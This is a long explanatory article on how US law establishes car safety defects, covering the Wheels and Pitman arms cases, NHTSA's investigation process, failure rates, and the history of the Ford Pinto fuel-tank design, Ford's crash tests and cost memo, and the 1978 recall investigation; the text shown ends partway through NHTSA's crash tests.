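# The Ford Pinto and Firestone Tire Recalls and the Question of How Many Deaths Make a Defect

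## How a car defect is established in United States law

The Ford Pinto and Firestone tire recalls are two of the best-known safety recalls in the American car industry. In 1978 Ford recalled about 1.5 million Pintos, small cars whose fuel tanks could rupture and burn when another vehicle hit them from behind. In 2000 and 2001 Firestone recalled millions of tires whose treads came off, mostly on Ford Explorer sport utility vehicles. People still compare other products that have killed people with these two cases when they ask how many deaths make a defect.

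No American statute or court has set a number of deaths that makes a car defective. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes vehicle safety standards and can order recalls. Its officials ask whether a part fails too often and whether the failures put people at unreasonable risk. In a recall, the manufacturer notifies owners that their vehicle has a safety defect or violates a safety standard, and offers a free remedy.

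### The 1966 Safety Act

Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966, after public attacks on dangerous car designs. The Act defines a defect almost circularly, as "any defect in performance, construction, components, or materials" of a vehicle or its equipment. Its definition of "motor vehicle safety" is more informative. It means performance that protects the public against "unreasonable risk of accidents" and, separately, against unreasonable risk of death or injury when accidents do happen. The Firestone tires fall under the first risk, since a tire that sheds its tread can cause a crash, and the Pinto's fuel tank falls under the second, since it caused harm only after another driver had hit the car.

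Senator Magnuson, who chaired the Senate committee, said the word "unreasonable" was included in the hope that "there will be some commonsense applied to this." He thought no statute could define what was reasonable.

The first duty lies with the manufacturer. Under the original Act, a company that determined in good faith that its product had a safety-related defect had to notify purchasers, but it did not have to pay for the repair. Congress required free repairs in 1974. A 1973 Senate report put the owner response rate at 75 percent when the manufacturer paid, compared with 7.6 percent in one case where General Motors (GM) refused to. NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020) states that a manufacturer must file a defect report within five working days of when it knew or should have known of the defect. Because the deadline depends on knowledge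 of a defect rather than a number of deaths, a company can be late before any deaths are reported and may not yet be late after several.

### From complaint to courtroom

Most recalls never involve a formal investigation. In 2019 NHTSA received 75,267 consumer complaints and oversaw 966 recalls, with only 88 formal investigations. Manufacturers often issue a recall after informal talks with the agency.

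NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation screens complaints alongside the death, injury and warranty data that manufacturers must file under a 2000 law. Anyone may also petition for an investigation, and NHTSA then has 120 days to grant or deny the request.

A case normally opens as a preliminary evaluation. The investigator asks the manufacturer for technical documents and a list of similar claims, and aims to finish within 120 days. If doubt remains, ODI upgrades the case to an engineering analysis, with a target of a year. The agency can then run its own tests and ask rival manufacturers for their failure figures. Investigators use those figures to make a peer comparison, measuring a product's rate of failures or deaths against the rates of similar products in similar use.

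If the evidence holds up and the company still has not acted, ODI may send it a letter requesting a recall. If the company refuses, NHTSA can issue an initial decision (in the 1970s, an initial determination), a formal provisional finding that a defect exists. The manufacturer then gets a hearing, after which the agency can make a final decision and order the recall. Few cases go this far, but in January 1976 NHTSA (1976) ordered Ford to recall an estimated 185,000 Mercury Capris because their windshield wipers could fail suddenly and throw the arm and blade off the car.

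If a manufacturer defies a final order, the government must sue to enforce it. A federal judge then hears the evidence afresh instead of deferring to the agency, and the government must prove the defect by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the defect more likely than not exists. This burden affects officials' decisions long before anyone files a suit. NHTSA's *Engineering Analysis Report and Initial Decision Regarding EA00-023* (2001), which set out the case against further Firestone tires, cited the burden and left out newer tires on which the evidence was not yet clear.

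### *Wheels*: what counts as a significant number

The test that NHTSA applied to Firestone came from a dispute over pickup trucks. GM had sold about 200,000 trucks of model years 1960 to 1965 with an optional three-piece wheel, some 810,000 wheels in all. In September 1968 the consumer advocate Ralph Nader wrote to the government about an injury accident in which a wheel had failed. GM found 53 failures in its records and blamed owners for overloading their trucks. It sent out warnings and offered free wheels for trucks carrying campers or other special bodies. In November 1970 the agency directed GM to notify the remaining owners of a defect. GM refused, and the government sued.

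In United States v. General Motors, a case about truck wheels, the government's lawyers submitted 160 sworn statements from owners, who reported 436 wheel failures. A statistician projected that the lawyers could have documented 1,503 failures by contacting every owner known to have had one. The trial judge ruled that a large number of failures proved a defect, whatever the cause. General Motors argued that only failures in trucks loaded within its limits should count.

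In *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), known as *Wheels*, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that a vehicle or part is defective if it has "a significant number of failures" in normal operation. Normal operation includes abuse that a manufacturer can foresee, such as some overloading and some neglect of maintenance. Failures from ordinary wear, such as a light bulb burning out, don't count. Failures from gross abuse don't count either, and the court's example was loading one of the trucks in the case to 12,000 pounds.

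In a footnote, the judges defined a "significant" number of failures as any number that is not *de minimis*, or trivially small. Whether a number qualifies depends on the facts of each case, including the part's failure rate, the failure rates of comparable parts, and the part's importance to the safe operation of the vehicle. The judges added that the failures normally will not be a substantial percentage of the parts produced. The 436 reported failures of the truck wheels came to about one wheel in 1,860, and the projected 1,503 to about one in 540. The judges still had no doubt that the evidence showed a significant number, and GM had never denied it.

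Under *Wheels*, the government also does not have to identify the engineering fault and can find a defect from the performance record alone. For a part that should last as long as the vehicle, a significant number of failures creates a presumption of a defect, and the manufacturer must then show that gross abuse or unforeseeable neglect caused them. The D.C. Circuit sent the case back for trial so that GM could try to show this, because some of the government's own witnesses had described heavily overloaded trucks, including one that weighed 9,700 pounds with its load.

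The presumption does not guarantee that the government wins. Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson of the federal trial court in Washington restated it in *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987), a case about the brakes of GM's 1980 X-cars, but ruled for GM after a long trial. The D.C. Circuit affirmed in *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1988), holding that the government had not shown a defect across the whole class of cars.

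### *Pitman arms*: when a risk is unreasonable

No one in *Wheels* disputed that a collapsing wheel is dangerous. The question of what makes a defect a safety defect came up two years later, over the pitman arm, which passes the movement of the steering shaft to the linkage that turns the front wheels. On 1959 and 1960 Cadillacs, the arm could snap without warning from metal fatigue, leaving the driver unable to steer. GM sold 26,424 replacement arms for those two model years, compared with 4,519 for the previous two and 4,423 for the next two.

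GM conceded that the arms were defective but denied that they were dangerous. Its experts testified that the arms broke only in parking and very slow turns, where losing the steering did little harm. NHTSA admitted that it had no documented injuries or deaths, although the cars had by then covered some 24 billion miles. One GM expert, Alan Tetelman, projected about 250 further failures before the last of the Cadillacs left the road. He expected them to cause one incapacitating injury and one lesser injury, with less than a 1 percent chance of a death. The trial judge found for GM.

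In *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1977), known as *Pitman arms*, the D.C. Circuit reversed the district judge in an opinion of a few sentences. It held that three undisputed facts together showed an unreasonable risk of accidents as a matter of law: replacement sales were six times the normal level, the arms failed while people were driving, and drivers lost control when an arm broke.

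Judge Leventhal, who had written *Wheels*, dissented in part because he would have let GM try to prove that the failures were harmless, though its attempt did not impress him. Tetelman had based his accident rate on the 64 complaints that GM counted as confirmed, two of which involved accidents, while parts sales suggested thousands of failures. The complaints that GM could not confirm, and so set aside, included about 19 accidents. Leventhal also thought that the Act covered only a systematic fault in a class of cars, not the occasional lemon. He was close to the majority on the point that matters most for the Pinto and Firestone. He wrote that if the case had come up when the Cadillacs were new, the government could have won "without waiting to see how many people would be hurt or killed."

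A defect can therefore be a safety defect even if it has caused no deaths. A long list of deaths proves little until someone links them to a part that fails more often than it should, because people die in every popular model of car. According to an archived agency page, *NHTSA's Process for Issuing a Recall*, NHTSA needs no set number of reports before it investigates, and in 1973 it expressly declined to adopt a rule defining a safety-related defect.

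### Defects and standards

NHTSA's other main tool is the safety standard, and in setting standards the agency publicly assigns a dollar value to lives. Standard 301, whose early drafting is part of the Pinto case, limits how much fuel a vehicle may leak in crash tests. In 2000 the agency proposed a tougher rear-impact test. The existing test used a rigid 4,000-pound barrier that struck the full width of the car at up to 30 miles per hour. The new one would use a lighter, deformable barrier that struck 70 percent of the width at 50 miles per hour.

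NHTSA's *Preliminary Regulatory Evaluation, FMVSS No. 301 Upgrade* (2000) sets out the costs and expected benefits of the change. The agency had crashed 13 models and seen six fail, so it assumed that 46 percent of new vehicles would need changes, at an average of $5 each, for a total of $35 million a year. About 57 people a year were dying in the crashes that the change addressed, and the agency expected to save between 8 and 21 of them annually once every vehicle complied. That works out to between $1.67 million and $4.38 million per life saved. Officials can compare that figure with the value of a statistical life, the sum a government counts as the benefit of preventing one expected death, and critics can dispute either number.

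NHTSA issued the final rule in December 2003 and phased in the rear test over model years 2007 to 2009. *Evaluation of FMVSS No. 301, Fuel System Integrity* (Pai, 2014), written for the agency, found 50 to 60 percent fewer fires in rear impacts. It estimated that the rule would save 23 lives a year once all vehicles complied, slightly above the top of the earlier range. Such estimates can be unreliable. A 1983 NHTSA study used data from a single state to credit the older version of the standard with preventing 400 deaths a year, but that figure was withdrawn in a 1990 re-examination for lack of evidence that the standard had saved lives.

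Nobody has to calculate a price per life in a defect case. The *Wheels* judges did read "unreasonable" as a commonsense balance between safety and expense, under which manufacturers need not build parts that never fail. But NHTSA did not have to show that notifying the owners of some 33,000 old Cadillacs was worth the money. A defect finding applies to cars that people already own, whereas a new safety standard applies to cars not yet built, and the six models that failed the proposed fuel test were not defective for that reason alone.

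### Counts, rates and exposure

The *Wheels* test depends on failure rates. Each rate divides the number of deaths or failures by the number of vehicles, vehicle-years, miles or tires, which is usually called the exposure. A vehicle-year is one vehicle on the road for one year.

NHTSA measures the fatality rate on American roads as a whole in deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. Its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts the year's deaths at 36,640 and the rate at 1.10, down from 39,254 and 1.19 in 2024. A November 2026 release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, estimates 16,750 deaths and a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026. The final counts come from the Fatality Analysis Reporting System (FARS), a census that NHTSA has kept since 1975 of crashes on public roads in which someone dies within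 30 days.

Ranking by count often gives a different result from ranking by rate. California had an estimated 3,630 road deaths in 2025 and Mississippi 639, but Mississippi was more dangerous per mile driven, with 1.52 deaths per 100 million miles against California's 1.11. Two rates can also produce different rankings, as in this invented example of two car models over one year.

| | Model A | Model B |
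|---|---|---|
| Cars on the road | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Miles driven per car | 15,000 | 8,000 |
| Deaths | 30 | 12 |
| Deaths per million vehicle-years | 30 | 24 |
| Deaths per billion miles | 2 | 3 |

Model A looks worse per vehicle-year, but Model B looks worse per mile. Both figures are correct, and an advocate for either manufacturer would quote the one that favors its car.

Deaths per vehicle sold is an even cruder measure, because a model that has been on the road for ten years has had more time to be involved in fatal crashes than one released last spring. The same problem affects the claim rate that tire makers often use, which is the number of failure claims per million tires produced. A tire that fails only after several years will have a low claim rate while it is new. In 2001, NHTSA noted that newer Firestone tires had fewer failures and a lower unadjusted rate than the older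 ones Firestone had already recalled, but that tires from two of the plants showed a similar failure trend when compared at the same age.

Fires raise a further difficulty because the numbers are small and the cause of death is often unclear. A case study of crashes from 1990 to 1993 led to an estimate of 143 burn deaths a year in rear impacts, but FARS showed only 112 deaths from any cause in 1998 in vehicles that had been hit from behind and caught fire. One crash in the sample had killed eight people and inflated the estimate, which NHTSA discarded. Pai found that burns caused about 62 percent of the deaths in rear-impact fires and the force of the crash caused the rest. She also measured the fires against two kinds of exposure, vehicles in fatal crashes and all registered vehicles. The number of vehicles in fatal crashes is easier to obtain, but it can change simply because other kinds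 of fatal crash become more or less common.

### How NHTSA ranks risks now

NHTSA has turned the *Wheels* considerations into a method for deciding what to investigate. Its 2020 paper describes the risk matrix, a grid on which investigators place each suspected defect by severity and frequency, each with five levels. Frequency is a rate of incidents over a defined period. Severity combines the worst injury the failure could cause with whether a typical driver would notice the problem in time. Each square of the grid is green, yellow or red.

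On the generic grid, a fault that could kill and gives no warning is yellow at the lowest frequency and red at every higher one. With a warning, the same fault turns red only at the fourth frequency level. A fault that could cause only minor injuries never turns red. ODI keeps separate grids for particular hazards, such as loss of steering, and its investigators also look at comparable vehicles and past cases. Severity depends on the harm a failure could cause, and incidents without injuries still raise the frequency, so neither axis is a count of deaths.

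NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation (ODI) has applied its risk-scoring method loosely. The Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General audited ODI in *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process for Safety* (2023) and found that a red score does not oblige the agency to open an investigation. In September 2021, 74 of the 182 issues under review had no priority score, including some that alleged fires and fuel leaks. The auditors followed ten of the highest-priority issues. More than eight months later, ODI was still reviewing five of them, including three with red scores, and had opened no investigation.

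Formal cases also ran late: in the auditors' sample from 2018 and 2019, preliminary evaluations had been open for an average of 617 days, against a target of 120, and engineering analyses for 1,001 days, against a target of 365. Officials told the auditors that an issue without a red score can still reach the agency's leadership if it is of "high interest", for instance because the press has covered it or it concerns driver-assistance technology. ODI had no written guidance on what counts as high interest.

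## Why Ford built the Pinto as it did and did not recall it before 1978

Ford put the Pinto on sale on September 11, 1970, to win back Americans who were buying the Volkswagen Beetle and small Japanese cars. Lee Iacocca, the Ford vice president behind the project, limited the car to 2,000 pounds and $2,000, which people at the company called the "limits of 2000." It was priced at $1,919, about $170 less than the upcoming Chevrolet Vega, according to *1978* (2006), a chapter on the Pinto recall in the textbook *Engineering Ethics*. At that price, even a few dollars of extra parts was a significant expense.

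Ford also developed the car quickly. Most accounts say it took 25 months from conception to production, compared with an industry norm of 43. Others say 38 months, roughly the time from the first planning in summer 1967 to the launch. On either count, Ford was already making the machine tools for the Pinto while engineers were still designing it. Tooling took about 18 months and could not be hurried. Mark Dowie wrote in *Pinto Madness*, the 1977 Mother Jones article that made the car notorious, that Ford had $200 million of tools in place, so a late change to the rear of the car would have been very expensive.

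### The tank behind the axle

The California Court of Appeal's opinion in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981) gives the fullest description of the fuel system. The suit concerned a 1972 fire that killed a Pinto driver and badly burned her 13-year-old passenger. The court had to resolve conflicts in the evidence in favor of the plaintiffs, who had won at trial, so its account is the strongest version of the case against Ford.

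On most new cars, engineers did their preliminary work before the stylists began, but on the Pinto the stylists went first. Their design put the fuel tank behind the rear axle, with only 9 or 10 inches of crush space, the room for metal to crumple before a blow reaches critical parts. The bumper was little more than a chrome strip. The body lacked the lengthwise rails and cross members that stiffened the rear of larger cars.

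In a hard enough rear impact, the Pinto's fuel tank moved forward into the differential housing, the casing in the middle of the axle that holds the gears driving the wheels. The housing had an exposed flange and a row of bolt heads that could puncture the tank. The filler pipe could also pull out when the tank and body moved apart, because a bracket held its upper end to the body and its lower end slid into the tank through a seal. The seams between the wheel wells and the floor could split and let gasoline into the cabin.

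The court noted that European and Japanese makers preferred to put the tank above the axle in cars this small. American makers, including Ford, put it behind the axle in their small cars. Ford's own Capri had its tank above the axle, but that position took up luggage space and did not suit the hatchback and station wagon versions of the Pinto. One Ford engineer told Mother Jones that with a Capri-type tank "you could only get one set of golf clubs in the trunk."

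### The slow arrival of Standard 301

No federal rule covered fuel leaks in rear impacts when the Pinto went on sale. The first version of Standard 301, issued in 1967, dealt only with frontal crashes. That October the government announced plans to add rear and side impacts and rollovers. In January 1969 it proposed a rear-impact test at 20 miles per hour with a moving barrier, and Ford publicly supported the proposal.

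In August 1970, the month Pinto production began, NHTSA proposed a stricter standard. Cars would have to survive a 20-mile-per-hour impact with a fixed barrier from January 1972, and a 30-mile-per-hour one a year later. The change from a moving to a fixed barrier made the test more severe at any given speed. A 4,000-pound barrier that hits a parked 2,000-pound car pushes it forward, so the car's structure absorbs only about two-thirds of the energy it would absorb in backing into a wall at the same speed. A 30-mile-per-hour hit from the moving barrier is therefore about as severe as backing into a wall at 24 or 25.

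Ford and the other manufacturers objected to the fixed-barrier test. Meanwhile, Ford decided to meet the milder 20-mile-per-hour moving-barrier test in all its cars by the 1973 model year. Mother Jones blamed Ford for the delay that followed. According to Dowie, the company argued first that car fires were a minor problem, then that rear-end collisions were rare, and finally that people in burning cars died from the impact anyway. Each time, NHTSA commissioned new studies or tests to check the claim.

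The government was partly responsible. In May 1973 William Haddon, president of the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, complained to a House hearing about NHTSA's inaction. He pointed out that under the agency's own plans, a rear-impact rule would not apply before September 1976, if at all (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Status Report*, 1973).

A federal rear-impact standard for passenger cars took effect in September 1976, starting with the 1977 models. When a barrier moving at 30 miles per hour hit a car from behind, the car could leak no more than an ounce of fuel before it came to rest and no more than five ounces over the next five minutes. The Pintos of model years 1971 to 1976 never had to pass a federal rear-impact test. For 1977, Ford added a plastic shield between the fuel tank and the differential housing.

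### What Ford's crash tests found

Ford knew about the weakness of a tank behind the axle before it built a Pinto. It had partly paid for a University of California, Los Angeles study that by 1968 recommended moving fuel tanks above the rear axle. In early 1969 its engineers rebuilt three Capris with the tank moved back, as on the planned Pinto, and crashed them. Tests of production cars followed within months of the launch. The textbook chapter *1978* gives these results:

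| Date | Car | Test | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1969 | Rebuilt Capri | Backed into a wall at 17.8 mph | Tank welds split, filler pipe came out, tank fell off |
| Early 1969 | Two rebuilt Capris | Hit by a moving barrier at 21 mph | Fuel leaked where the filler pipe came out or from a punctured tank |
| Late 1970 | Production Pinto | Backed into a wall at 21 mph | Filler pipe came out, bolt punctured tank, both doors jammed |
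| December 1970 | Production Pinto | Hit by a moving barrier at 19.5 mph | Filler pipe came out, left door jammed |
| Early 1971 | Pinto with two side rails | Backed into a wall at 21 mph | No leak |
| Early 1971 | Car with a rubber bladder in the tank | Backed into a wall at 26 mph | No leak |

In the late 1970 wall test, the rear of the Pinto crushed 18 inches, about twice its available crush space, in less than a tenth of a second. The December test was worse in one respect, because the car failed at slightly under Ford's own target speed.

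Dowie wrote that Ford ran eleven tests before production, at an average of 31 miles per hour, and that eight of the tanks ruptured. That average is much higher than the speeds in the table. The table's lower speeds are more damaging to Ford, because a tank that ruptures at 31 miles per hour may be no worse than its rivals, whereas one that fails at under 20 would be vulnerable in ordinary city traffic.

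The fixes were cheap. The Court of Appeals of California listed side rails at $2.40 a car, a smooth differential housing at $2.10, a shield between the housing and the tank at $2.35 and a bladder at $5.25 to $8. A stiffer structure, a smooth axle, a better bumper and eight more inches of crush space, costing $15.30 in total, would have kept the tank safe when a car the size of a Ford Galaxie hit it at 34 to 38 miles per hour. The Galaxie in the *Grimshaw* crash had slowed to between 28 and 37 miles per hour when it hit the Pinto.

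Ford's papers show that it waited to save money and because the law did not yet require better tank protection. In September 1970 its chassis engineers expected that the fixed-barrier tests would probably force the company to move its tanks above the axle, but they recorded no plans to move any. They called the Pinto the car line with "most difficulty in achieving compliance." By April 1971, after seven more crash tests, a financial review estimated that protecting each tank would cost $4 with a rubber "flak suit" around it or $8 with a bladder inside. The staff recommended waiting until 1976 to add either, which would save $10.9 million over 1974 and 1975. Managers discussed the review at a meeting that month. A confidential memo of October 26, 1971, ruled out further improvements for 1973 and later Pintos until "required by law."

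The $10.9 million covered most of Ford's car lines, not just the Pinto. The review compared the cost of parts with the likely dates of federal rules, and the portion that the court reproduced contains no estimate of how many people would burn in the meantime.

Ford's rivals were not much better at higher speeds. For Haddon's hearing, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety ran six tests in which one 1973 car hit the back of another at between 36 and 40 miles per hour. The tank failed in all six struck cars, including a Vega, a full-size Plymouth and a Toyota. The Plymouth and the Toyota caught fire. The Pinto's differential housing tore its tank, which leaked more than a quart a minute. These tests cannot show whether the Pinto failed at lower speeds than the others did, which was the real complaint against it.

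### The recall office and its threshold

Ford's next chance to act came after the cars were on the road. Dennis Gioia, who later became a professor of management, took charge of coordinating Ford's recalls in 1973 and left the company in 1975. *Pinto Fires and Personal Ethics* (Gioia, 2013), an essay first published in 1992, describes his job as handling about 100 active recall campaigns, more than half of them about safety. One concerned the wheels of 12 heavy trucks and another the power steering pumps of millions of cars.

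With that many cases, Gioia needed a quick way to sort new reports. A problem got attention if it occurred often or had a directly traceable cause. Reports of Pintos "lighting up" after low-speed rear impacts met neither test, because they arrived slowly and nobody in the office could point to a part that had failed. In the Corporate Crime Reporter interview *Penn State’s Denny Gioia and The Homicide Prosecution Of Ford Motor Company* (2016), Gioia said that an ordinary recall recommendation took 25 to 50 reports and that the Pinto file never held more than five.

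This is as close as the Pinto story comes to a numerical threshold, and it was a poor one because it counted reports without accounting for exposure. Ford built some 1.9 million Pintos for the model years 1971 to 1974, so five reports is a tiny rate per car. But very few cars are hit hard from behind in any year. The office needed to know what share of those burned, and it had no such figure. The count also depended on somebody blaming the car. Gioia suspected that reports were few partly because people did not at first assume that a component had failed, and a driver who burns to death after being rear-ended looks like the victim of the other driver.

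The other route, traceable cause, could have worked with very few reports. In the mailing-list post *New Yorker article* (2015), the safety researcher Drew Rae argued that "traceable cause" had no logical or mathematical definition at Ford, and meant a pattern that would persuade colleagues and then executives to agree to a recall. Gioia's account of the two votes on the Pinto supports this.

Before the first vote, Gioia visited the depot where Ford kept failed parts and wrecked vehicles, which some employees called the "Chamber of Horrors." He was revolted by a burned-out Pinto there and put the car up for review, although its file contained little evidence. Colleagues asked what evidence there was, and everyone, including Gioia, voted against recommending a recall. They did not know about the crash tests of 1969 to 1971.

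The group voted a second time after the test results reached the recall office, in 1974 by Gioia's later recollection. There was now a traceable cause, the bolts on the axle housing. Ford compared the Pinto with its competitors and found that other small cars also crumpled badly and that their tanks failed at only slightly higher speeds. In the essay, Gioia called the Pinto "merely the worst of a bad lot." The group again voted against a recall because it could not see how to justify one for a car that performed so much like its competitors.

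In the 2016 interview, Gioia said instead that the second vote favored a recall and that executives rejected it after seeing the comparison with rival cars. Texas Public Radio (2020) repeated the earlier version, in which Gioia voted against a recall both times. The 1992 essay is probably more reliable, because it is closer to the events and less flattering to Gioia. In both versions, the comparison with other cars settled the matter.

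Under the *Wheels* test, peer comparison can help to prove a defect. Ford's recall staff instead used it to excuse a car because its rivals were nearly as bad. That reasoning can never lead to the recall of a whole class of dangerous cars. The staff also did not ask whether a fix costing a few dollars would have removed most of the risk, though the crash tests had already shown that it would.

Gioia blames what psychologists call a script, a learned routine for what to notice and what to do next. By this account, ethics never came up because the routine for sorting reports did not include it. Gioia benefits from this sympathetic explanation. But Gioia owned a Pinto throughout this period and sold it to a sister, which seems unlikely for someone who knew the car was extremely dangerous.

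### The Grush-Saunby memo

The most famous document in the case had little to do with these decisions. In 1973 two Ford analysts, Grush and Saunby, wrote "Fatalities Associated with Crash-Induced Fuel Leakage and Fires" for the company to send to NHTSA, which was proposing to limit fuel leaks in rollovers. Ford opposed the rule, and the memo compared the rule's costs and benefits to society for all manufacturers' cars and light trucks.

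| Item | Number | Value of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the fix | 12.5 million vehicles | $11 | $137.5 million |
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| Total benefit | | | $49.5 million |

The cost was nearly three times the benefit, so on these numbers the rule was not worth having.

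The $200,000 came from NHTSA, which in 1972 had put the cost to society of a road death at $200,725. About 86 percent of that was the victim's lost future productivity, $10,000 was for pain and suffering, and $900 was for the funeral. The figure was not an estimate of what Ford would have to pay a bereaved family in court.

The rule's benefits would have equaled its $137.5 million cost if each life had been valued at about $689,000, almost three and a half times the $200,000 that Ford used. This break-even value is the cost minus $13.5 million for injuries and vehicles, or $124 million, divided by 180 deaths. In 2024 prices it is roughly $4.9 million, and the $200,000 figure, which came from NHTSA, is about $1.4 million. The Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $13.7 million for 2024. At that value, the rule's benefits would be more than two and a half times its cost,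 even without a higher value for burn injuries.

Most of the gap exists because federal agencies now base the figure on how much people will pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their risk of dying, which gives much larger values than lost earnings do.

The result also depended on the number of injuries and the price of the fix. Mother Jones objected that serious burn injuries outnumber burn deaths by about ten to one, while the analysts had assumed equal numbers. With 1,800 injuries instead of 180, the benefit rises to about $158 million and exceeds the cost even at $200,000 a life. Dowie also complained that a $5.08 bladder would have served the same purpose as the $11 fix. The lower price alone would not have made the benefit exceed the cost, since 12.5 million bladders would have cost $63.5 million. With the memo's other figures, the fix had to cost less than $3.96 per vehicle.

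The memo came too late to have shaped the Pinto's design. Ford launched the car in 1970, NHTSA published its value of a life in 1972, and the analysts wrote the memo in 1973. Dowie presented it as Ford's reason for leaving the Pinto alone, and many people still read it that way. Safety Research & Strategies (2016), a consultancy that investigates product hazards, described it as showing that paying death and injury claims was cheaper than fitting a countermeasure. Even Gioia's essay treated it as the calculation behind the car's design, though Gioia did not see it while working at Ford and acknowledged in 2016 that it came too late.

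### A deliberate trade or a routine?

Dowie charged that Ford's top officials knew the tank would rupture, built the car anyway because the tools were ready, and then put off fixing it for eight years because they calculated that saving lives was not worth the money. His article prompted the federal investigation that led to the 1978 recall.

The sociologists Lee and Ermann (1999) rejected this story in *Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative*. They used original documents and interviews to argue that nobody at Ford made a "decision" to market an unsafe car. In their view, the Pinto resulted from separate departments following their own routines within a wider network of companies and regulators. They called it a case of "sensible bloodshed", harm caused by institutions working as they normally do.

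A good deal of the evidence supports them. For at least a year, the recall office worked without the crash results that other engineers had. Those engineers ran the tests to see how cars would perform under proposed rules, and once the rules were final, they used them to define an adequate tank. Ford's two rivals in the small-car market put the tank in the same place. The memo that is supposed to prove that Ford traded lives for money was an argument with a regulator about rollovers.

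The 1971 papers are harder to fit into their account. The April review recommended delaying tank protection that engineers expected to need, and stated how much the delay would save. Vice president Harold MacDonald chaired the meeting that discussed it. Harley Copp, who had run Ford's crash testing, testified that top management approved the Pinto knowing that the tank was vulnerable and the fixes were cheap. Copp had left Ford on bad terms, but the engineer who took over the crash tests agreed that the results had gone up the chain of command.

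It is less clear how far up the company the crash-test results went. The California Court of Appeal concluded that the officials who approved production knew the results, and Iacocca gave the final approval. But one of the engineers who spoke to Mother Jones said that nobody had told Iacocca about the tank because "that person would have been fired." If so, Dowie's own source undercuts the claim that Iacocca knowingly sold a dangerous car, though the account also suggests that employees were afraid to tell him about safety problems.

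Lee and Ermann are right that no surviving document shows anyone at Ford weighing Pinto deaths against profits. But managers did choose to save a few dollars a car by leaving a known weakness unfixed. They could treat the fix as an ordinary question of timing because they recognized no deadline except the government's.

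## The federal investigation and the 1978 Pinto recall

Like Ford's recall staff, NHTSA saw early reports of Pinto fires and did not act on them. In April 1974 the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, petitioned the agency to recall the car after lawyers told the group about three deaths and four serious injuries in rear-end crashes at moderate speeds. NHTSA decided this was too little evidence to justify a defect investigation. The center's *Ford Pinto Fuel-Fed Fires* gives a slightly different account, in which the petition "languished" at the agency until 1977, but either way NHTSA did not investigate for three years.

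Some of the Center's seven casualties may also have been among the handful of reports in Ford's own file. Neither NHTSA nor Ford's recall office knew what share of rear-end crashes set a Pinto on fire, so NHTSA could not tell whether seven was a high number.

### From the magazine article to the investigation

On August 10, 1977, Dowie and Ralph Nader held a press conference in Washington to publicize "Pinto Madness", which Dowie had written partly from documents in the Center's files. The magazine printed a coupon that readers could mail to NHTSA to demand a recall. The Center resubmitted its petition on the day of the press conference, and NHTSA opened an investigation on August 11.

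Mother Jones put the number of burn deaths at 500 "by conservative estimates" and said it could be as high as 900, counting people it said would have escaped serious injury if their Pinto had not caught fire. Ford replied in September with a news release that used NHTSA data to reach very different figures.

NHTSA opened the case one day after the press conference, without a new count of deaths. Lee and Ermann argue that the article forced the agency to act, because Dowie had accused its officials of giving in to the car industry and they knew the public would be watching. The Center's history also credits publicity over the *Grimshaw* verdict, which came in February 1978, too late to have prompted the opening of the case. That publicity may have put pressure on NHTSA afterwards, because the agency announced its finding three months later.

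### The 38 cases

NHTSA's investigators collected reports from Ford and other outside sources, and by May 1978 they knew of 38 cases in which a Pinto had leaked fuel or burned after a rear impact. In those cases 27 people died and 24 others suffered nonfatal burns. The Center for Auto Safety (2009) gave the number of deaths as 26 in a later petition about Jeeps.

The investigators also checked FARS, which showed 17 deaths between January 1975 and the middle of 1977 in crashes where a Pinto burned after a rear impact, or about seven a year. Mother Jones's lower estimate of 500 deaths over the Pinto's first seven years works out to about 71 a year, more than ten times as many. NHTSA probably missed some deaths from before 1975, when no national census existed, but fewer Pintos were on the road then. The true number was much closer to 27 than to 500.

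Even the figure of 27 deaths could overstate the harm done by the design. NHTSA did not estimate how many of the victims would have survived without a fire, or how many of the crashes were violent enough to rupture the best fuel system of the time. It also did not compare the Pinto's record with that of other cars, although the *Wheels* decision had named the failure rate of comparable parts as a factor to consider. Comparing the raw failure rates in the two cases doesn't help much either. NHTSA's finding covered about 1.9 million Pintos, so 38 failures came to one car in 50,000, while the reported failures in *Wheels* came to one wheel in 1,860. But a truck's wheels carry its weight on every trip, whereas a Pinto's fuel tank was at risk only in a rear impact. NHTSA ran crash tests to find out how easily the tank failed in such impacts.

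### The crash tests

Lee Strickland, an NHTSA engineer, had to decide whether the fuel tanks of the Pinto and the Chevrolet Vega justified a forced recall. In the normal Standard 301 test, a moving barrier hit the car at 30 miles per hour, and testers measured how much Stoddard fluid, a solvent much harder to ignite than gasoline, leaked from the tank.

Strickland's group changed nearly all of this:

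1. They replaced the barrier with a full-size Chevrolet Impala, which was heavy and had a rigid front end.
2. They put weights in the Impala's nose, so that it would slide under the Pinto's bumper and strike the tank as squarely as possible.
3. They filled the tanks of both cars completely with gasoline.
4. They switched on the Impala's headlights, which gave any spilled fuel a ready source of ignition.
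5. They ran the Impala into the back of the Pinto at about 35 miles per hour.

Two 1972 Pintos burst into flames on impact. The higher speed alone made the impact considerably harder, since a vehicle has 36 percent more kinetic energy at 35 miles per hour than at 30.

NHTSA's other tests gave less dramatic results that are easier to interpret. In one, at just over 30 miles per hour, a 1976 Pinto's tank emptied in less than a minute. The rule for 1977 cars allowed only a few ounces to leak.

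Strickland defended the method as an approximation of the worst crashes that happen on real roads. Each of the changes has some basis in ordinary driving. Cars carry gasoline, people drive at night with their headlights on, and a car's nose dips when the driver brakes hard before a collision. These conditions less often coincide with two full tanks and a heavy car, but Strickland's group combined them all in every test.

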